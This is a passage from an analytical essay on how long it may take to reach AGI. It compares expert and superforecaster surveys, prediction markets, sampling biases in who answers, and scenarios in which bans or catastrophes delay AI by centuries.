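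The definition of AGI also affects forecasts. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, using a looser definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said such a system already exists, another 43.7% expected one within five years, and 3.9% said it can't be built.

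In the same survey, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. That share and the 66% who said that AGI exists or will within five years add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers believed both and didn't think that needing a breakthrough meant a long wait.

### The far end of the surveys

A median doesn't show how the later half of the probability is spread. An older survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, which Muehlhauser considered the best available in 2015, also asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely. The median answer was 2070, but the mean was 2168, with a standard deviation of 342 years. Nobody could sensibly have named a year in the past, so with a spread that wide, at least one respondent must have chosen a year after about 2800. A few experts expected a wait of many centuries, or at least couldn't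 rule one out, but the typical expert gave only a 10% chance to anything after 2070.

Muehlhauser's 70% range in 2015 was 10 to 120 years, which left some probability for dates after 2135. He called the estimate unstable and said that if he forgot it and somebody asked him again, he might well answer 15 to 90 years.

The best recent evidence about late dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026, and defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

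- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert puts the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

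This is a big change from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Part of the difference comes from the definition of AGI, since the tournament's covered human labour in general and the new one leaves out physical work.

The other 20% covers arrival in 2110 as well as arrival in 2400 or never, so only part of it is the probability that AGI is centuries away. It also includes futures in which wars or bans prevent AGI before 2100, and futures in which AGI exists but most of the panel won't call it that. Such a disagreement is quite possible, since a fifth of Cybernews's respondents think AGI has already arrived.

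Davidson's formula gives a rough idea of how much of the 20% could be for very late dates. Suppose all of it is for AGI that simply takes until after 2100. There would have been 144 failed years by then. The chance of another 126, which would bring us to two centuries from now, is 54% with a starting guess of 1 in 2 and 78% with 1 in 300. Multiplying these by 20% gives an 11% to 16% chance that AGI is more than two centuries away. The chance is lower if some of the 20% is for bans, disasters or disagreements about what "AGI" means.

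People with much earlier medians also leave room for late dates, often out of modesty. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He holds back the remaining 25% mainly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". He also allows for the outside view, since some smart people disagree with him. These are good reasons to be uncertain, but not to expect AGI in 2300 rather than 2060.

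Prediction markets are less useful for very late dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that, as of early 2026, the markets' central estimates for AGI were in the 2030s. A trader who is sure that AGI is three hundred years away can bet against its arrival by 2035 and collect in nine years, but has little reason to bet on 2326 because the payment would come long after the trader's death.

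### Who answers

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the true median for the field is earlier than 2042. The people who didn't reply could also move the median earlier or later. The answers date from 2024, before the coding agents that changed many people's minds.

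The Forecasting Research Institute's panel probably thinks harder about its answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. It also reports that some of the superforecasters qualified by making very accurate predictions on a public site for geopolitical questions, which are settled within a few years rather than a century.

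People who knew more about AI used to predict later dates. In a 2018 survey cited in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median expert predicted an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI said 2039. In GovAI's own survey of the American public, the answer was 2026. By 2026, experts were predicting earlier dates than the public, at least for nearer milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

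Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate, so short-term accuracy doesn't settle whose long-term dates to trust.

### Halts and disasters

Human-level AI could also be centuries away if people stop building it. AI Impacts' forecasts mostly leave this out because they assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. A world war or a collapse of industrial society would break that assumption, and a worldwide ban arguably would too. Muehlhauser listed societal collapse and a decision not to build AI among the events that could upset any forecast. He also listed some that could bring AI sooner, such as a discovery of how the brain produces general intelligence.

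There is some support for slowing AI development. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. 80,000 Hours lists a statement, signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, that calls for an international effort to develop the means to manage the speed of development, not for a permanent ban.

To delay AI by two centuries, a ban also has to last that long. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a worldwide ban begins. The chance that one begins by 2042 is then about 15%. If the ban has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it has an even chance of lasting 34 years but less than a 2% chance of lasting two centuries. If the yearly chance of a breakdown is only 0.5%, the ban still has just a 37% chance of lasting two centuries. In this example, the chance that a ban begun by 2042 delays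 AI by two centuries is between 0.3% and 5.5%.

Falling prices would make a long ban harder to enforce. If computing kept getting 30% cheaper each year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $23,000 in thirty years. Governments would have to restrict chips as well as AI research, and keep doing so in every country that can make chips.

A catastrophe could stop the work without any enforcement. The delay would depend on how long people took to rebuild chip factories and the industries that supply them, which we have no good way to estimate. Hanson's shrinking population would have the same effect more slowly. Portfolio reports that the median researcher gives a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but that would normally happen after very capable AI had arrived, so most of that risk doesn't count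 toward a late date.

A delay for any of these reasons would make a forecast of "centuries" correct without supporting the claim that AI is hype. Governments would be unlikely to agree on a worldwide ban, and enforce it for generations, if they thought the technology didn't work.
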